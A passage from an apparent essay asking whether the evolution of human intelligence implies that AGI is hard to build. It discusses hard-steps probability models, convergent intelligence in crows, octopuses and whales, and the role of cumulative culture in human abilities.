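| Sex | a way to combine genes from two parents | designs they can combine at will | only if they imitate evolution, and then easily |
| Multicellular animals | bodies in which many cells cooperate | computers wired together | no |
| Neurons | cells that send fast signals and change with experience | simplified artificial neurons | perhaps in part |
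| Large brains | circuits that become more capable as they grow, despite the cost in food and time | as much hardware as they can afford | yes for the circuits, no for the biological costs |
| Language | shared symbols, and brains that can learn them | existing languages and huge amounts of text | yes for the learning, no for the symbols |

Sexual reproduction shows that a step can matter greatly to evolution for reasons that engineers can ignore. According to Carter, it let evolution go faster in large populations and may have helped fill the air with oxygen, because the more varied life that followed left more carbon buried in the ground. A programmer can get the first benefit with a few lines of code that mix two candidate solutions, and doesn't need the second.

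Shulman and Bostrom think that evolutionary steps that depended on lucky geology or a lack of meteor impacts are unlikely to pose a serious problem for AI designers, but they are less sure about early neurons. Computer models predict the behaviour of single neurons well, yet they might leave out something subtle that matters. Some biologists think that neurons evolved more than once, which would make it less likely that the models are missing something extraordinary.

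Our ancestors could also have been lucky in the kind of nervous system they evolved. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that most planets with animals quickly evolve some kind of nervous system, and that the first kind to appear takes over and leaves no room for others. If only a few kinds can be scaled up to human level, most planets get stuck. This is a try-once step, so it would leave no trace in the dates. Engineers could also get stuck on a method that stops improving, but they can drop a method far more easily than a lineage of animals can drop its nervous system. They can also examine brains that already work, and Shulman points out in the slides for his talk that animal nervous systems are easier to study and dissect.

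### A good language for genes

According to Shulman and Bostrom, the computer scientist Eric Baum argued in 2004 that some of the steps relevant to AI happened long before nervous systems evolved, because the way the genome is organised is itself a valuable representation for an evolutionary search.

A representation here is the form in which a search encodes its candidate designs. It matters because it determines what a small random change does. Changing one random character in an ordinary computer program will probably break it. But a mutation in a gene that controls growth can lengthen a limb, and the bones, muscles and blood vessels will usually still fit together. Evolution can make steady progress only if a fair number of random changes leave something that works.

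Baum very roughly estimated that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived, and argued from this that evolution cannot have found its designs by trying every possible genome. DNA has four letters, so there are 4^N possible sequences of length N. Even 10^40 trials would only be enough to test every sequence of about 66 letters, and the human genome has about 3 billion.

Shulman and Bostrom object that Baum did not consider luck across many planets. Including every planet in the observable universe would make little difference. If each of 10^24 stars had a planet with as many creatures as Earth has had, there would be 10^64 trials, enough for about 106 letters. Luck could replace a good representation only in a universe vastly larger than the part we can see.

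Baum's point therefore seems right about evolution, but its importance for AI depends on how the AI is built. It is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to evolve intelligence in software, because a simulation that starts with simple neurons would also need a way to describe and vary them that works as well as the genome. If evolution needed rare luck to find the genome's organisation, the search could take far more computation than an estimate based on the number of neurons. The problem matters less to engineers who design a system and then train it by calculating how to adjust its settings. They also need a representation that responds well to small changes, but artificial neural networks already respond well enough to learn many tasks.

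### Codes that specify their own readers

In the recent paper *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Mikhail Prokopenko and colleagues also put one of the hardest steps near the beginning of life. They argue that the genetic code and symbolic language were harder steps than the others, and that each required a code and something to interpret it to appear together.

The genetic code matches three-letter sequences of DNA or RNA to the building blocks of proteins. A cell reads it with molecular machinery, and the instructions for that machinery are written in the same code. The code is useless without the machinery, and the cell cannot build the machinery without the code. Prokopenko and colleagues write the code as C and its interpreter as I. The code specifies the interpreter, so I = f(C), and the living thing that results preserves and copies the code, so C = g(I). The system can last only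 if it reaches a code that reproduces itself through its own interpreter:

C = g(f(C))

They call a transition an *algorithmic bottleneck* if it involves symbols that stand for something else, machinery that turns those symbols into results, and a loop in which the symbols help specify or maintain that machinery. Complex cells and multicellular bodies may have been hard to evolve, but by this definition they were not algorithmic bottlenecks.

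Language meets the conditions less literally. Words affect only listeners who can interpret them, and the cooperation that language makes possible gives people a reason to keep using and teaching it. This is hard to start, because a signal is worth making only if others understand it and worth learning only if others make it. Cooperation has the same problem. In the Stag Hunt game, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. The stag is worth more, but a hunter who doubts the other will choose the hare. Better signals would help them trust each other, but they have little reason to develop better signals until they cooperate.

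Prokopenko and colleagues suggest that such a system has a *saddle point*, which is like the top of a mountain pass. A ball rolling down the ridge moves towards the pass, but a slight push to either side sends it into a valley. In the same way, a population might come close to language but end up with a simpler system of signals that works well enough. They mention the waggle dance, which honeybees use to show each other where to find food. The dance refers to something out of sight, as language does, but bees cannot put one message inside another, and nothing remains of the dance when it ends.

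If this is right, we cannot tell from the dates how hard these steps were. A population that does not take a step early may settle into a stable alternative and never take it, so the few successes tend to come early. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall's dead ends have the same effect.

The theory is a conjecture. Prokopenko and colleagues do not estimate how improbable either step was, and they state that their games do not simulate how the steps happened. They accept that long, gradual change probably came before each step. Gradual change might therefore have led most of the way to language, especially if a few words were already useful to a group without grammar.

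In 1983, Carter named almost the same pair, the establishment of the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". Mills and colleagues take the second to mean a change in thought and behaviour after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. By 2007, Carter described the last step as the appearance of animals with very large brains. The lists share the genetic code, which bears on AI only if Baum is right, but differ on whether the last step was a better brain or a shared language.

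A hard step in the evolution of the brain should worry engineers more than one in the development of language. If the breakthrough was an improbable arrangement of neurons, engineers may have to find it or something equivalent. But if it was the establishment of a shared language in a population that had none, they can bypass it, because AI systems can learn from text people have already written instead of having to agree among themselves on what words mean. Prokopenko and colleagues say human language is special because it lets people keep symbols outside the brain and combine them without limit, and that neither ability depends on biology. Computers have been able to do both since the 1950s, but they lacked a good way to interpret the symbols. AI systems have made great progress on that problem without going through anything like the evolution of language.

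### Since the split from chimpanzees

The last few million years of human evolution matter most to AI if the other apes already have nearly everything a brain needs. Shulman and Bostrom use the hard-steps model to conclude, with high confidence, that at most one hard step has happened in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees shared a common ancestor.

A stricter argument is that hard steps should take about a billion years on average, roughly as long as the Earth has left, so a change that took only a few million years seems far too quick to have been one.

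A short calculation shows what the model really implies. Suppose that there were n hard steps, and that the last one has just finished, 4.4 billion years after the habitable window opened. The other hard steps could have happened at any time in that period with equal probability. The chance that at least one of them happened in the last s billion years is then

1 − (1 − s/4.4)^(n − 1)

With four hard steps and s = 0.006 (6 million years), this is about 0.4%. The table gives the same calculation for longer periods, using rough dates from Shulman's slides.

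| Period | Chance of a second hard step, if n = 4 | If n = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Since the split from chimpanzees (6 million years) | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Since the first primates (about 70 million years) | 5% | 9% |
| Since animals became diverse (about 580 million years) | 35% | 57% |

Two hard steps since the split from chimpanzees are therefore very unlikely. Shulman also thinks that more than one since the first primates is unlikely, and the calculation supports this, though less strongly. It does not show that more than one hard step is unlikely over the whole history of complex animals, when most brain evolution took place.

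The calculation cannot rule out a single recent hard step, because it assumes that such a step has just finished. The stricter argument wrongly measures the wait for a step from when the successful lineage separated from its relatives. The wait begins when the step first becomes possible, which may be long before that separation.

Suppose the last hard step was a change in brain organisation that any large-brained animal could have undergone. Many lineages would have had a chance at it for a very long time before one succeeded. The dates allow this, since Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall note that some animals have been big enough to carry a human-sized brain for hundreds of millions of years. The model also doesn't require a single route to intelligence. In the branching version that Overcoming Bias describes, many processes compete at each fork.

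The dates do count against a hard step that first became possible in our own recent ancestors. Suppose the step needed some combination of hands, diet and social life that did not exist until 6 million years ago. If it was hard, then on the rare planets where it happens at all, it is about equally likely to happen at any time in the 6 million years since then or the billion years that remain. The chance that it happens within the first 6 million years is therefore 6/1,006, or 0.6%. If the average wait was 6 million years, that chance is 63%, so our history favours the easier version by about 100 to 1. Moving the start back to 18 million years ago, near the beginning of the great apes, raises the chance for a hard step only to about 1.8%.

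Catastrophes could weaken both results. On planets where all the hard steps happen, steps that a disaster can undo tend to follow one another within about the average interval between disasters. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall date larger brains to the last 10 million years and language to the last million. For two hard steps to fit into 6 million years, something would have to threaten the new ability every few million years. Global disasters seem unlikely to be that frequent, but ordinary extinction might be enough if only one or two species had the ability. Shulman and Bostrom considered a similar objection and thought it was weaker at plausible rates of catastrophe, because a longer gap between disasters gives hard steps much more time to happen. Neither pair estimated how often early human relatives nearly died out, so the 0.4% is less certain than it appears.

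Mills and colleagues doubt that there was a final breakthrough. Anthropologists have struggled to find any single ability behind human technology that other species lack even in a simpler form. Human-like intelligence might also have evolved more than once among our extinct relatives, such as the Neanderthals, and our species may have displaced the others. These points are consistent with the last step being easy, but they don't rule out a hard one, since even a difference of degree between humans and other species can depend on an unlikely change in the brain.

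If there was no hard step after the split, the difference between a chimpanzee's brain and ours should not be a great obstacle for engineers either. Shulman concluded in his slides that there might be little warning between AI at the level of a mouse or chimpanzee and human-level AI. The hard part would then be reaching the level of an ape, and the calculation gives much less reason for optimism about that.

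### Does a long evolution mean a hard problem?

Some roboticists have taken the time evolution spent on an ability as a measure of how hard it is. In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that computers could play board games and do well on intelligence tests but could not see or move as well as a one-year-old. His explanation was that animals have been refining their senses and movements for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. People now call the observation Moravec's paradox.

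Rodney Brooks, another roboticist, made a similar argument in the 1990 paper *Elephants Don't Play Chess*. Evolution took about 3 billion years to get from single cells to fish, but humans appeared only in the last few million. Brooks inferred that language and reasoning must be fairly simple for a creature that can already sense its surroundings and act in them. He recommended that researchers start with simple robots.

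This conflicts with the hard-steps model, in which the time a hard step took on Earth is almost no guide to how improbable it was. The late arrival of reasoning might mean that it was easy once animals could see and move, or that it was the hardest step of all and most planets never get that far. The dates alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations, although they are evidence against a hard step that first became possible in apes.

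The time a trait took to evolve is a better guide to how hard it is to build when evolution proceeds by many small, fairly probable improvements. More time then usually means more improvements, and an engineer may have to make a comparable number. Moravec's explanation of why sight and movement are difficult makes most sense on this assumption. But evolutionary time also includes periods when too little oxygen held life back or species were adapting to new diseases, and most of Brooks's 3 billion years passed before any animal existed. A problem can also require much refinement without requiring luck. Eyes evolved far too often to have needed much luck, yet Moravec was right that sight was hard to program.

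The progress of AI is a rough test of whether older abilities are harder for machines. If they are, machines should have mastered the newest human abilities first and the oldest last. Some of the record fits this pattern. Computers were doing arithmetic in the 1940s, and one beat the world chess champion in 1997, but robots that can do ordinary housework in an unfamiliar home have taken much longer to develop.

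The rest of the record fits Moravec's argument badly. A specialised program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, in 1996, but AI systems did not settle any of the most famous open problems in mathematics until 2026. A defender of Moravec could fairly reply that few people can solve such problems either, so they do not test ordinary human reasoning. That reply does not apply to sight and conversation. Animals could see hundreds of millions of years before anyone could speak, but programs could label photographs about as accurately as people by around 2015, several years before any could hold a fluent conversation on almost any subject.

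The supply of training data probably explains more of this order than the evolutionary age of the abilities does. The internet holds enormous numbers of pictures and far more text than a person could read, but few records of the forces a hand uses to fold a shirt. Someone in 1990 who ranked these abilities by age would have been right about chess and housework, but would have expected research mathematics before conversation and conversation before sight, broadly the reverse of what happened.

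## Do clever birds, octopuses and whales show that intelligence evolves easily?

The dates of human evolution don't show how hard it was to get from the first nervous systems to apes. Clever animals outside the human line are better evidence about this. For us to exist, each ability that human intelligence requires had to evolve once among our own ancestors, but it did not have to evolve again in crows or octopuses. Therefore, under the self-sampling assumption with a reference class of human-level observers, a second origin is not subject to the selection effect, and neither is echolocation.

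### How much a second origin is worth

Suppose that some ability, such as solving problems as well as an ape, has a constant chance of evolving somewhere outside the human line, and that the average wait is b billion years. The chance that it has still not evolved after t billion years is e^(−t/b), so the chance of at least one second origin is

1 − e^(−t/b)

The ancestors of humans and octopuses separated a little over half a billion years ago, so t is about 0.5. The chance of a second origin is then 0.63 if b is also 0.5, and 0.0005 if b is 1,000. Finding a second origin therefore favours the shorter wait by about 1,260 to 1.

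A second origin can help us distinguish long waits from even longer ones, unlike the dates of our own evolution, because once b is much longer than t, every tenfold increase in b makes a second origin ten times less probable. Suppose someone gives equal probability to each tenfold range of b between 0.1 billion and 10^10 billion years. At first, about 75% of their probability lies above 50 billion years. After they learn of a second origin, less than half a percent does, and raising the upper limit of the range would barely change that figure.

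More origins would greatly strengthen the case if they were independent. The probability of three or more further origins in half a billion years is 0.08 if b is 0.5 and about 2 in 100 billion if b is 1,000, a ratio of roughly 4 billion to 1. But the calculation fails if all the lineages benefited from the same piece of luck, most obviously luck in a shared ancestor, so the age of that ancestor matters a great deal.

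| Animals | Last common ancestor with humans | What the ancestor probably had |
|---|---|---|
| Whales and dolphins | 90 to 100 million years ago | a small mammal's brain |
| Elephants | about 100 million years ago | a small mammal's brain |
| Crows and parrots | about 320 million years ago | a simpler vertebrate brain |
| Octopuses | at least 560 million years ago | a very primitive nervous system |
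| Comb jellies | more than 600 million years ago | possibly no neurons at all |

### What crows can do

Corvids, a family that includes crows, ravens and jays, are the best-studied case. Shulman and Bostrom cite a New Caledonian crow called Betty, who bent a straight wire into a hook without training and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Biologists later found that wild-caught crows of this species often bend their twigs, so Betty may have applied a natural habit to a new material. In *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows*, Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009) tested seven captive birds on tasks that required up to three tools in sequence. The tests revealed new tool-using abilities, but the researchers warned that different mental processes can produce the same behaviour.

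This is especially a problem for experiments on planning. In the usual test, an animal chooses between one useful object and several useless ones, and can use the object only later. An animal may pass without thinking about the future, because it likes the object that earned it food before.

*New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) describes a stricter test. The team, which included researchers who disagreed about whether animals plan, registered its method in advance. Crows first learned to use a stick, a stone and a hook to get food from three different devices. Each crow then saw one device for a minute. Five minutes later, in another compartment, it chose from the three tools, a distractor and a small piece of apple. Ten minutes after that, it could go back to the device. All three tools had earned food before, but only one would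 work on the device the crow had seen.

Nine birds began training and four reached the final test, where guessing would have given about 2 correct choices out of 10. Three scored 9, 7 and 7, and the fourth scored 3. The stick had earned the most food during training, so birds that simply preferred the most rewarding tool would have chosen wrongly. This is good evidence that some crows can prepare for a specific task, although three birds are too few to show how common the ability is.

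Boeckle and colleagues thought that learning by association was an unlikely explanation, but could not rule it out. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, had already simulated an associative learner with two kinds of memory, one for the value of an action in a given situation and one for the value of the situation itself. If a tool regularly leads to food, having the tool becomes rewarding, so the learner can build a chain of actions without imagining its end. The simulation reproduced the main patterns in an earlier study of ravens, which had chosen objects they could not use until 15 minutes or 17 hours later, and in a similar study of apes.

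This explanation would affect the evolutionary argument in two ways. Lind notes that programs using related learning rules beat people at chess and Go, so a simple method can achieve more than most people expect. This fits the hypothesis that simple algorithms for intelligence are easy to find. But most animals learn by association, and crows probably inherited the ability from ancestors they share with us. If crows plan by association alone, then only a good use of this method evolved a second time, not the method itself.

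Other tests suggest that crows have a wide range of cognitive skills. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* compared ravens with apes on a broad set of tasks and found similar abilities. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* reports that the brains of corvids and parrots weigh only 1 to 25 grams, compared with about 400 grams for a chimpanzee's.

Part of the explanation is that birds pack neurons tightly. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016) reports that the brains of parrots and songbirds, which include corvids, contain on average twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same weight. The forebrains of large parrots and corvids have at least as many neurons as those of some primates with much bigger brains.

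The location of neurons in the brain also seems to matter. In *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species*, Ströckens, Neves and colleagues (2022) counted neurons in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. Three corvid species had over 300 million in each half of the brain, ostriches had about 200 million, and pigeons and chickens had fewer than 100 million. In the regions that combine information instead of receiving it directly from the senses, the corvids had twice as many neurons as the ostriches, even though ostrich forebrains weigh about three times as much. This pattern is consistent with the idea that these neurons make crows clever, but six species are too few to prove it.

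### Did birds and mammals evolve their circuits separately?

Most of the mammalian pallium is neocortex, a sheet with six layers of neurons. Birds have clusters of neurons instead, and anatomists once thought this meant that birds could not be very intelligent. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), Harvey Karten found in the 1960s that the two kinds of brain contain similar circuits, and concluded that both groups had inherited them from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later found that the circuits grow from different parts of the embryo, and concluded that they had evolved separately. In February 2025, *Science* published three studies relevant to this dispute.

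In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues compared chicks, geckos and mice. In all three, one group of neurons receives information from the senses, a second combines it, and a third sends the result to other parts of the brain. The researchers labelled newborn neurons at different stages of growth to find out when and where each group formed. In one major chick circuit, the receiving neurons formed first, whereas in mice other neurons formed before them and the combining neurons formed last. The chick and mouse circuits also grew from different regions of the embryonic pallium. The researchers concluded that the circuits had probably evolved separately and become alike because they do similar work.

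The conclusion assumes that inherited circuits keep the same pattern of development. The team had some support for this from the cerebellum, which helps control movement and whose circuits form in much the same order across these groups. Some biologists give more weight to which genes the mature neurons use, and that evidence is mixed. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, also published in *Science*, found that birds share most types of inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, with mammals and reptiles. Outside the hippocampus, a region important for memory, the excitatory types had diverged. But *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* compared the stretches of DNA that control genes, and found that excitatory neurons in one bird region still resemble those in the deep layers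 of the mammalian neocortex.

Experts interviewed by Quanta Magazine disagreed about whether Karten or Puelles had been closer to the truth, but the dispute has only limited bearing on the evolutionary argument. The circuits that Rueda-Alaña and colleagues traced process sensory information, and chickens have them too. *Conscious birds* also reports that layers and columns like those of the neocortex occur only in the sensory areas of the bird pallium. Crows differ from chickens mainly in having more neurons outside those areas, and that difference arose long after birds and mammals had separated. Ape-like problem solving therefore evolved a second time in crows, even if birds and mammals inherited their basic circuits from a common ancestor. If the circuits also evolved separately, a larger part of the route to intelligence evolved twice.

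### Octopuses

Octopuses are a more independent case. Shulman and Bostrom describe the ancestor they share with us as a tiny, wormlike creature that was also the ancestor of earthworms and nematodes. Octopuses went on to evolve a large central nervous system and, for their body size, more nervous tissue than fish or reptiles. They open jars, solve puzzles and escape from tanks. In Indonesia, biologists have filmed them carrying coconut shell halves across the sea floor to use later as shelter. In Naples in 1992, octopuses that watched a trained octopus attack either a red or a white ball then tended to attack the same colour.

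An octopus has about 500 million neurons, but roughly two-thirds of them are in its arms, which control much of their own movement. This layout is so unlike a vertebrate's that the behaviour octopuses share with clever vertebrates probably did not come from an inherited plan for a large brain. It also makes the two hard to compare. Researchers have done fewer experiments on octopuses than on corvids or apes, and opening a jar is much weaker evidence of general intelligence than choosing the right tool for a future task.

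Octopuses' lives seem badly suited to intelligence. The common octopus lives for only a year or two, mostly alone, and a mother dies at about the time her eggs hatch, so she cannot teach her young. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, a short life leaves little time for the benefits of better learning to outweigh the disadvantages of a larger brain. This may explain why octopuses did not become more intelligent, even if their kind of brain could have improved further.

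### Whales and elephants

Whales, dolphins and elephants are the weakest test of how easily the early steps toward intelligence evolve, since the ancestor they share with us was already a mammal with a neocortex. But they show that large brains evolved several times from a small mammal's brain. A sperm whale's brain weighs about 8 kilograms, an elephant's nearly 5 and a human's about 1.4. Weight alone is a poor guide to ability. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum. Its cerebral cortex has about 5.6 billion, while ours has about 16 billion.

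In both groups, animals learn from others of their own kind. Some dolphins in Shark Bay, Australia, protect their snouts with sponges while they search the sea floor for food, a technique they mostly learn from their mothers. Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that judged elephants comparable to the great apes, based on their tool use, sense of number, empathy and ability to recognise themselves in a mirror. In one experiment, a young Asian elephant called Kandula rolled a large cube under fruit that was too high to reach, then stood on the cube.

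Dolphins have no hands and cannot make fire under water, so even a much cleverer dolphin might never develop technology. An elephant can pick up and move objects with its trunk, but it has only one. Because of these limits, the absence of dolphin or elephant technology is not a reliable measure of what their brains could do.

### Luck in a shared ancestor

All these animals could still owe their intelligence to one improbable event that happened before their lines separated. Their common ancestor's nervous system may have been unusually easy to extend, and evolving one like it may be a step that each planet gets only one chance at and most fail. In his slides, Shulman lists this as one of three possible explanations for clever animals. The other two are that intelligence is easy to evolve, and that there is a hard step between ape-like or crow-like intelligence and ours.

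Finding more species of clever animals cannot rule out the last explanation. Under that explanation, crows, octopuses and elephants all inherited the same lucky advantage, so their existence shows how easily intelligence evolves *after* that luck, but not how rare the luck was. The 4 billion to 1 figure calculated earlier has the same limitation.

The eyes of people, octopuses and flies share some inherited genes, although their structures are very different and biologists often use them to illustrate convergent evolution. Shulman and Bostrom note that all of them detect light with proteins called opsins and use some of the same controlling genes, such as PAX6, which the common ancestor already had. Brains may also share inherited components. *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* describes types of brain cell that have stayed much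 the same across vertebrates whose forebrains have very different shapes. The inhibitory neurons that birds share with mammals may be another example.

Octopuses limit how much of the difficulty of evolving intelligence could be hidden in shared ancestry. Anything they and humans both inherited had to be present in a very simple worm. That could include features of neurons or of how genes guide their growth, but not the arrangement of a large brain. Engineers might still need to copy those early features. But if the innovations that matter to AI came mostly after the first nervous systems, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest, convergent evolution provides evidence about much of the period in which they appeared.

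Comb jellies might be evidence that neurons evolved more than once. These transparent sea animals swim with rows of tiny beating hairs and have nerves but no brain. Sponges have no nerves, so if the comb jellies' line was the first to separate from all other animals, either neurons evolved twice or they evolved once and sponges later lost them. In 2023, Darrin Schultz and colleagues compared which genes sit together on the same chromosomes in different animals, and found that comb jellies had separated first. In the same year, Pawel Burkhardt and colleagues found that part of a young comb jelly's nerve net is one continuous, fused network, whereas the neurons of other animals are mostly separate cells. Comb jellies also lack many of the chemical messengers that other nervous systems use.

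These differences suggest that neurons evolved separately in comb jellies and other animals, but they could also have developed after a single origin. The two groups share many genes involved in nerve signals, some of which are older than animals, and other studies find that sponges, rather than comb jellies, separated first from all other animals. If neurons did evolve twice, their evolution probably didn't require extraordinary luck. But two origins would not show that both kinds of neuron can support a large brain, since no comb jelly has evolved one.

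### Did the dinosaurs have to die?

Another possible source of shared luck is much more recent. One suggestion is that relative brain size (brain size compared with what is usual for an animal's body size) stopped growing during the age of the dinosaurs and began to rise immediately after an asteroid killed most of them 66 million years ago. If so, intelligence might require an impact large enough to kill the dominant animals but not everything else. Ravens, elephants and humans would then all have benefited from the same accident, and would count as one case instead of three.

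Fossil skulls do not fit this history well, because they show that brain size was not stuck throughout the period. Brains leave an impression on the inside of the skull, which palaeontologists can measure with X-ray scans. In 2011, Timothy Rowe and colleagues found that relative brain size had already increased in early relatives of mammals by about 200 million years ago. In 2013, Amy Balanoff and colleagues found that several dinosaurs closely related to birds had brains at least as large for their bodies as that of *Archaeopteryx*, one of the earliest known birds.

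Ornella Bertrand and colleagues reported in 2022 that mammals' brains became smaller relative to their bodies for about 10 million years after the impact, because their bodies grew faster than their brains. Their relative brain size increased later. Daniel Ksepka and colleagues found in 2020 that the largest relative brain sizes among birds evolved separately in parrots and corvids.

The fossils do not rule out a weaker version of the suggestion. Mammals may have needed the large dinosaurs to disappear before they could grow big enough to carry a large brain, and whales, elephants and apes all appeared afterwards. If so, it would be a mistake to multiply their likelihood ratios as if the cases were fully independent. We do not know whether octopuses also depended on the asteroid impact, because their soft bodies rarely leave fossils and their brains almost never do. If intelligence needed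 such an impact to evolve, it would be rarer on other planets but no harder to design.

### The distance from a crow to a person

Even if the shared ancestors had no lucky traits that made intelligence easier to evolve, the clever animals show only that roughly ape-level intelligence is fairly easy to evolve from a simple nervous system, because none of them has reached human level. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with a chess program, which can beat any person at chess using methods that do not carry over to other tasks. A crow's brain might likewise use methods that work well up to a certain level but cannot be extended much further.

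Body size and the need to fly may have limited birds' intelligence more than the design of their brains did. In most groups of mammals, neurons get larger as the brain grows, so additional neurons need more and more space. Ströckens and colleagues point out that songbirds and parrots avoid this, as primates do. In the corvids they studied, about 2 grams of pallium held over 300 million neurons. At that density, 16 billion neurons, the number in the human cortex, would weigh a little over 100 grams, while the actual human cortex weighs more than a kilogram.

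But even a larger number of bird neurons might not do the same work as a mammal's. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* argues that birds lack the long connections that mammals' pyramidal neurons provide, and so need more neurons for the same computation. The calculation shows that a bird's brain at human scale would fit in a skull, but nobody has seen one at anything like that scale, so we don't know whether it would think like a person.

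Shulman and Bostrom argue that the first species to reach human-level intelligence may prevent others from doing so, so the lack of a second one on Earth need not show that the last steps are hard. Humans have driven many animals to extinction and taken over the role of the planet's main tool user, and all the other human species have disappeared. If this is typical, most civilisations will find no equals on their own planet, however easily intelligence evolves. The argument is weaker for species that could not compete with us through technology, such as dolphins.

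Timing alone explains much of the absence of other human-level species, whether or not humans block their evolution. Suppose a new human-level species would appear once every 10 million years on average, which would be very quick by evolutionary standards. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years, so the chance that another has appeared in that time is 1 − e^(−0.3/10), or about 3%.

This still leaves the question of why no animal evolved human-level intelligence before us. Some relatives of today's dolphins had very large brains for their bodies 15 million years ago, and crows and parrots have also had millions of years to become more intelligent. But if one of these animals had built a civilisation, humans would probably not have evolved, and its members would be asking this question instead. Any estimate of how fast human-level intelligence evolves must therefore correct for this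 selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom compare this correction to the one used in estimating how often disasters that would have killed everyone occur. The lack of an earlier civilisation is the same evidence as the fact that we evolved late, and it counts only against human-level intelligence evolving very quickly.

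## Do humans owe their abilities to better brains or to accumulated culture?

Crows and octopuses show that something like an ape's problem solving evolved more than once, but this cannot explain how one lineage of apes became a species that builds telescopes. The obvious explanation is a better brain, and the other is *cumulative culture*, the knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one individual could invent.

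The answer affects what premise 1 of the evolutionary argument means when it says that evolution produced human intelligence. If each human brain is a powerful reasoner, evolution had to find such a reasoner, and engineers may have to find one too. If human abilities come mostly from culture, evolution may only have had to alter an ape's brain enough for knowledge to start accumulating. Our species spent most of its 300,000 years without farming, writing or mathematics, so evolution alone did not produce many of the abilities that people expect of AGI.

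### What stranded explorers did not know

In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) accept that people are probably cleverer than chimpanzees, but argue that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. Their main example is the Inuit of the central Arctic. To survive a winter there, a person needs layered caribou-skin clothing with waterproof seams, a snow house, a stone lamp that burns seal fat, and a harpoon with a detachable head. They also need to know how to find a seal's breathing hole and wait beside it silently.

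In 1846 ice trapped the British explorer John Franklin's two ships at King William Island, where Inuit had lived for almost a thousand years. The expedition had three years' food and a large library, but when the food ran short, its members could not live off the land and all died. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island starting in 1903, learned from the Inuit how to make skin clothing and hunt seals, and survived with his whole crew.

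Franklin's and Amundsen's expeditions are less comparable than they seem, because Franklin had well over a hundred men and Amundsen had six. The Inuit lived there in small groups because food was scarce, so even expert hunters might not have been able to feed Franklin's crews.

*The Secret of Our Success* (Henrich, 2016), a lecture on the book of the same name, describes a similar case from Australia. The explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died after they were stranded at Cooper's Creek in 1861 and could not catch enough food. They had lived on fish from local Aboriginal people and on nardoo, a fern that those people made into flour. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the explorers probably left out the steps that make it safe.

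Reasoning can even make matters worse. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it edible. A cook who reasoned that the procedure could be shortened would notice nothing wrong, because amounts of cyanide too small to taste can still cause serious illness over time.

These cases show that human intelligence is not enough without local knowledge, but not that it is unnecessary. In two winters, Amundsen learned skills that no chimpanzee could have learned from the same teachers.

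### How knowledge accumulates and disappears

Copying takes less effort than working something out, but that alone does not make a population better off. While copiers are rare, they benefit from other people's discoveries without the effort of making them, so copying spreads. As it spreads, more people copy someone who also copied, and their information goes out of date as conditions change. Copying stops spreading when it works no better than learning for oneself. In simple models, the population is then no better adapted than if nobody had ever copied.

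Boyd and colleagues describe ways out of this trap. One is to copy others only when a problem is too hard to solve alone. People can also imitate whoever is most successful and make small improvements to what they have copied. A small random change to a good bow improves it about half the time, whereas a large one nearly always makes it worse. Someone who inherits a good design therefore needs much less ingenuity than someone who designs a bow from scratch.

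If techniques depend on copying, a small population should sometimes lose them. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older people in an isolated Inuit group in north-west Greenland, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The survivors remembered kayaks, bows and fish spears but could not make them. The group went without these tools for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived. It then adopted them at once and grew in number, so it had clearly not given them up as useless.

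Tasmania is a larger and more disputed case. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and when Europeans arrived its people had a simpler set of tools than the mainlanders. In 2004 Henrich explained this with a model in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most learners fall short, but in a large population somebody is likely to do better than the expert:

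average change in skill per generation = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α is how far learners typically fall short, β is how much they vary, and N is the size of the population. If α is eight times β, the skill improves in any population above about 1,700. For a skill slightly harder to copy, with α nine times β, the threshold is about 4,600. Tasmania had perhaps 4,000 people, so its population could have kept the first skill while gradually losing the second.

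The anthropologist Dwight Read replied that the simpler tools suited Tasmanian conditions, and that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends more on the environment than on population. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues also questioned whether people really learn by copying the single best expert. Tasmanians stopped making bone tools thousands of years after the sea had isolated them, and a change in climate or diet might explain the loss as well as a shortage of experts does. The Greenland case is better evidence of loss because the cause and the recovery are both on record.

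In a *transmission-chain experiment*, each participant sees the work of earlier ones before trying the task. In 2008 Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen found that, in chains of ten people, paper aeroplanes flew farther and spaghetti towers grew taller towards the end of a chain. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues asked chains of five people to adjust weights on a wheel so that it rolled down a track as fast as possible. The wheels got faster along the chains, but the participants' understanding of what made them faster did not improve.

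The second experiment is direct evidence that a technology can improve faster than anyone's understanding of it. But both experiments used tasks that take only minutes. Helena Miton and Mathieu Charbonneau objected in 2018 that such experiments rarely show a chain of participants achieving more than one person could with the same amount of practice.

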